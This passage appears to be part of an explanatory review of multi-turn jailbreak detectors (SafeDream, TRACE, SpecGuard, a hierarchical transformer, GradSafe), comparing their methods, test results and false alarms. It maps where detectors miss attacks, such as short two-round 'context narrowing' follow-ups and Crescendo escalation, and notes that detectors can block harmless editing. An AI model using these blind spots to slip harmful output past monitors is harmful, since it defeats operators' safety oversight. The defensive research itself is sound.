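The simplest method gives the whole dialogue to one transformer, which compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the dialogue's length. A dialogue of 24 messages, each 256 tokens long, requires 6,144², or about 37.7 million, comparisons in each layer. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the security company Zscaler that needs less computation. It first processes each message separately, which takes 24 · 256², or about 1.6 million, comparisons per layer.

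The first network condenses each message, marked as the user's or the assistant's, into a summary of 768 numbers, and also keeps a set of numbers for every token. A second, smaller network compares the summaries with one another, uses the numbers for individual tokens, and estimates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. In the main test, a probability of 0.5 or more counted as an alarm.

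The detector does not use the newest answer, so at the follow-up it would score u₁, y₁ and u₂. These include the first 256 tokens of the essay at most, or roughly 190 English words, if the software cuts off the end of a long message, as is usual. The third part of a 600-word essay would then be lost. Messages in Hu and colleagues' test average only about 210 tokens, so a good score there does not show that the detector can handle an essay.

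SafeDream, by Yan and colleagues, works from a language model's internal values instead of the text. At each turn, it runs the prefix oₜ, including all earlier answers, through the model Qwen2.5-7B and reduces the values at one layer to 69 numbers related to safety. A small classifier converts these into a risk rₜ between 0 and 1. SafeDream then updates a running total:

Λₜ = log(rₜ / (1 − rₜ))

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), with G₀ = 0.

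Here κ is the average of Λ in harmless conversations. The total G stays near zero in an ordinary chat and climbs when successive turns are riskier than average. SafeDream raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold A.

If G is approaching A, SafeDream also simulates the next three turns, eight times with user messages drawn from attacks and eight times with harmless ones. It warns early if the attack messages push the total much higher than the harmless ones do. The simulation adds less than a tenth of a second. Access is a larger obstacle than speed, because customers of a closed model usually can't read its internal values.

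In TRACE, Miah and colleagues trained the chat model itself, rather than a separate detector, to write an assessment before every answer, based on the whole dialogue, including its own earlier answers. The model lists any signs of manipulation from a set of eleven types, then rates how plausible harmless and hostile readings of the user's intent are. Finally, it gives a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers fully at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

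The cautious option suits editing requests. The film-club assistant could write more about guilt and leave out the murderer's name, which would satisfy a member who simply liked the passage. But the user has to wait for the assessment, which averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless dialogues and 521 under attack.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, replace the learned score with explicit rules. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who trained models on single harmful requests.) SpecGuard uses word lists and text patterns to establish up to 15 facts about each round, such as whether the user states a harmful objective or the answer gives procedural detail. Ten rules combine these facts. Four of them apply within one round, and six link a round to the next. One linking rule is

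F(H ∧ X(C ∧ Q)).

F means "in some round", X means "in the next round", and ∧ means "and". H is true if the user states a harmful objective, C if the user asks to continue or reuse earlier content, and Q if the answer gives specific, substantive help without effectively refusing. The rule matches when the user states a harmful objective in one round, then asks to continue and gets a helpful answer in the next round.

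SpecGuard holds back each new answer until it has checked all ten rules, so it can use y₂ as evidence. It took about 14 milliseconds per round on an Apple M4 processor. For every match, it records the rule, the rounds and the text behind each fact, so a reviewer can check why an alarm went off. But these records leave the operator with a store of sensitive excerpts, some from conversations that SpecGuard flagged by mistake.

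All four designs use the assistant's earlier text in some form, whereas Defensive M2S discards it. Hu and colleagues assume that the protected model or its tools produced that text. But when the client supplies the conversation history, the protected model may not have written or screened the assistant text in it.

### What two rounds can show

A running total works best when evidence builds up slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that κ is −2 and A is 5. In a long attack where every turn has a risk of 50%, Λ is 0, so each turn adds 2 to the total and the alarm goes off in the third round. The film-club conversation ends before the third round. If the essay request looks ordinary, G₁ is 0, and the follow-up can trigger the alarm only if Λ₂ is at least 3, or a risk of about 95%. The simulation could trigger it at a lower risk if the follow-up brought the total close enough to A.

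SafeDream can stop the second answer by raising an alarm at the follow-up, because it runs before the model replies. That alarm has a detection lead of zero turns. For a lead of one turn, SafeDream would have to raise an alarm at the request for the essay, which the club allows.

SafeDream's average leads of 1.06 to 1.20 turns were therefore measured on a different kind of attack. The dialogues in its main test collection average about five turns. The lead also depends on what counts as the first harmful answer. Yan and colleagues labelled the answers with three classifiers and required two to agree, which gave a lead of 1.11 turns on the main collection. When one classifier was enough, the alarm came an average of 1.53 turns after the first harmful answer.

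SpecGuard's linking rule can't match the film-club conversation, even if the second answer names the purser. The member's first request states no objective that the club forbids, so H is false. SpecGuard also has a fact that marks a dialogue's context as harmful. A rule that combined this fact with a request to continue might catch the follow-up, but it might also block a critic who wants to extend an essay on a murder mystery.

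Li and colleagues' results suggest that SpecGuard does worse on short dialogues. On the SafeMTData collection, its F1, a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.934 for dialogues of three or four rounds, 0.953 for longer ones and 0.939 overall. The longer dialogues are about three times as numerous as the three- and four-round ones, so these two groups alone would give an overall score closer to 0.953. Li and colleagues give no separate score for the 152 dialogues with fewer than three rounds, but these must have lowered the overall score, and the published totals imply that their F1 was below 0.9.

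TRACE also finds most of its evidence late. During attacks, it flagged at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and in 85% of seventh turns. Some of this delay is appropriate, since many attacks open with a harmless message. TRACE can also act on a single message that contains enough evidence. Against an automated single-message attack with ten attempts per request, it reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 90.8% to 38.3%.

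The content of the rounds therefore matters more in TRACE than their number. Its list of signs includes splitting a task into harmless parts and approaching a forbidden subject through a related one, and a two-stage request may show either. But the model has to infer these signs from an essay and an ordinary editing request, without the repeated pressure found in longer attacks.

In the four papers' test data, the category closest to the follow-up is Hu and colleagues' "context narrowing", where a harmless discussion ends with the user demanding a harmful rewrite of what came before. Only 253 of the 98,626 training conversations and 469 of the 5,856 test attacks are in this category, and Hu and colleagues do not report a separate score for it.

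We can learn almost nothing from the overall result about how well the detector catches context narrowing. It caught 92.1% of all attacks and missed about 465, so it could have missed nearly every case of context narrowing and still scored the same. The misses are probably spread more evenly, but only a separate score could show that. The test cases also have 7 to 15 messages, while the film club example has three, and their last message asks for something harmful more openly than the film club follow-up does.

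### Detection rates and ordinary editing

The three external detectors did well in their own tests.

| Detector | Test collection | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Their own | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| SafeDream | XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| SafeDream | SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| SafeDream | SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% |
| SpecGuard | SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% |
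| SpecGuard | SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SpecGuard | SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% |

The detectors cannot be ranked from these rows, because the groups tested them differently even where the collection has the same name. For example, two of the groups used the guard model WildGuard for comparison on SafeDialBench. Yan and colleagues found that it flagged 17.7% of harmless conversations, while Li and colleagues found that it flagged 0.9% in English and 1.2% in Chinese. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, whereas Li and colleagues used the collection's own labels. Other differences in set-up may also have contributed to the gap.

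Comparisons within one paper also have limits. In Hu and colleagues' test, their detector caught more attacks and flagged fewer harmless conversations than the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, which caught 78.3% of attacks and flagged 5.8% of harmless conversations. But they had trained the detector on the broad types of attack used in the test, while Opus 4.7 is a general model.

Miah and colleagues found that TRACE cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the next-best defence. TRACE's training did not include two of these attacks, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The same training lowered the average for Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%, so the benefit is not limited to one model.

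TRACE also stayed helpful, fully complying with 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive-sounding subjects, compared with 93.0% for the original Llama model. Its training data included 600 harmless conversations on such subjects, but the test used only single prompts, so it did not measure how often TRACE would refuse to make a harmless edit after a long discussion of a sensitive subject.

Even with a low false positive rate, most alarms can be wrong when attacks are rare. In Hu and colleagues' test, 95.9% of alarms were correct, but about 42% of the conversations were attacks. The writing service in the earlier example has only 20 harmful conversations in 100,000. At the rates in the table, the detector would catch about 18 of them and flag about 2,800 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 150 would be correct. Blocking every flagged conversation would mostly interrupt legitimate work, so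 it would make more sense to use the alarm to trigger a slower check or a cautious answer.

None of the four papers reports how often harmless requests to lengthen or rewrite a passage cause an alarm. Hu and colleagues come closest, with 390 short, harmless conversations that contain polite follow-ups, but they give no separate false positive rate for these. The rate for editing requests could be higher than the average because they resemble some of the patterns that detectors flag.

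In SpecGuard, for example, one fact records whether the user is trying to evade safety rules, and a request to rephrase something is enough to make it true. Every rule needs several facts, including substantive help from the assistant, so the request alone does not cause an alarm. But someone who asks for a clearer version of a passage on a sensitive subject has already supplied part of the evidence for an alarm.

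A false alarm should not disrupt the rest of the conversation. When SpecGuard withholds an answer, it leaves the stored trace as it was before that answer, so the match does not carry over to the user's next message. SafeDream's total can fall when later turns are less risky than average, but if the total is well above A, the alarm may continue through several harmless messages.

### When more context made detection worse

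A study from September 2026 seems to count against reading the whole conversation. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested an existing detector, GradSafe, on dialogues. GradSafe adds a compliant opening such as "Sure" to the text it checks and computes a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector compares each new gradient g with a stored reference g*:

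S = cos(g, g*).

A score near 1 means the two point in almost the same direction. Sheta and colleagues scored a conversation by computing S for every window of W consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score. With W = 1, the detector scores each message alone.

The first test compared 537 jailbreaks written by people with 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. With three-message windows, the AUROC was 0.98. It fell to 0.76 when the synthetic conversations were replaced with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, chosen to match the attacks in length.

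The threshold transferred even less well. A setting that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real WildChat conversations. Some of those conversations contain jailbreak templates, so some of the alarms may have been correct, but a filter that flags this many conversations is too disruptive to use in a real service.

Larger windows then lowered the score on the real chats.

| User messages per window | ROC-AUC on real chats |
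|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.787 |
| 3 | 0.761 |
| 7 | 0.736 |
| All together | 0.738 |

The same pattern held in long conversations, those with seven or more user messages. Scoring windows of one or two messages reached 0.86, while scoring all the messages together reached 0.74.

Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution. A simplified case shows how this could happen. Suppose one of n messages has a gradient that points exactly along the reference, and the others have gradients of equal length at right angles to it and to each other. If the window's gradient is their sum, then

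S = 1 / √n.

The score is 1 for the harmful message alone, 0.58 in a window of three and 0.38 in a window of seven. The harmless messages lower the score even though the harmful one is still there. Real gradients do not combine this neatly, so the example illustrates the explanation but does not prove it.

The context added in the study contained no assistant text, so the study does not undermine the case for giving a filter context in the film club example. GradSafe read only the user's messages. Like Defensive M2S, it would receive the same text whether the assistant's third part is about the final scene or the music.

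Sheta and colleagues found further support for this when they tested 149 successful conversations produced by Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually. With single messages, the ROC-AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. With windows of three, it was 0.31, which means harmless chats tended to score higher than the attacks. The harmful content in these conversations typically appeared in the model's answers, which were not part of the detector's input.

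There is also a difference between the best possible detector and a particular one. If f can be any rule for deciding, then

lowest error of f(oₜ) ≤ lowest error of f(uₜ),

because a rule that receives the whole conversation can ignore everything except the newest message. More text therefore cannot make the best achievable result worse. A fixed method such as GradSafe has no such guarantee. It scores everything in the window together and has no way to set irrelevant messages aside.

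Hu and colleagues tested whether the way a detector combines messages affects its accuracy when the messages stay the same. They kept the network that encodes each message as a summary, but replaced the second network, which combines the summaries, with a plain average. The averaging version caught 75.6% of attacks and flagged 4.6% of harmless conversations, compared with 92.1% and 2.8% for the full detector. Unlike a plain average, the full detector can give more weight to the messages that matter.

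Li and colleagues held the extracted facts constant and changed only the rules. Four of the rules do not link rounds, and adding the six that do caught 172 more attacks on the English part of SafeDialBench but produced 14 more false positives. In Yan and colleagues' test, shuffling the turns lowered the AUROC of SafeDream's network from 0.908 to 0.633, so the detector relies on how a conversation develops. None of these experiments tested implicit reference on its own, but each shows that how a detector combines turns can matter as much as how many it receives.

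Sheta and colleagues do not recommend single-message windows for every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ranking of window sizes reversed, and scoring all the user messages together worked best. But the best ROC-AUC on that model was only 0.59, so no window size made the detector useful. They also tried three ways of correcting for harmless context, including subtracting its contribution, and none beat the original three-message windows.

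Their finding about synthetic chats is also relevant to SafeDream. GPT-4o wrote all the harmless conversations in SafeDream's tests, so the false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0% may not hold for real users. Hu and colleagues' harmless set includes 2,800 WildChat conversations and 666 that users had shared from ChatGPT, so their 2.8% false positive rate is a somewhat more convincing estimate for ordinary traffic.

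False positives can also become more likely as a conversation gets longer. A detector that keeps the highest score from any message has another chance of a false positive with each message, much as Erase-and-Check does with each shortened version it checks. If each user message independently had a 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 3% over three messages and 26% over thirty. SafeDream's running total has a similar weakness, since random fluctuations have more opportunities to push it to the threshold A in a longer chat.

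Sheta and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on the operator's own harmless traffic and adjusting them for conversation length. This is particularly important for a service that wants to catch two-round attacks, because a threshold low enough for a single follow-up to trigger an alarm also makes false alarms more likely in long editing sessions, where an author may ask for dozens of harmless rewrites of the same document.
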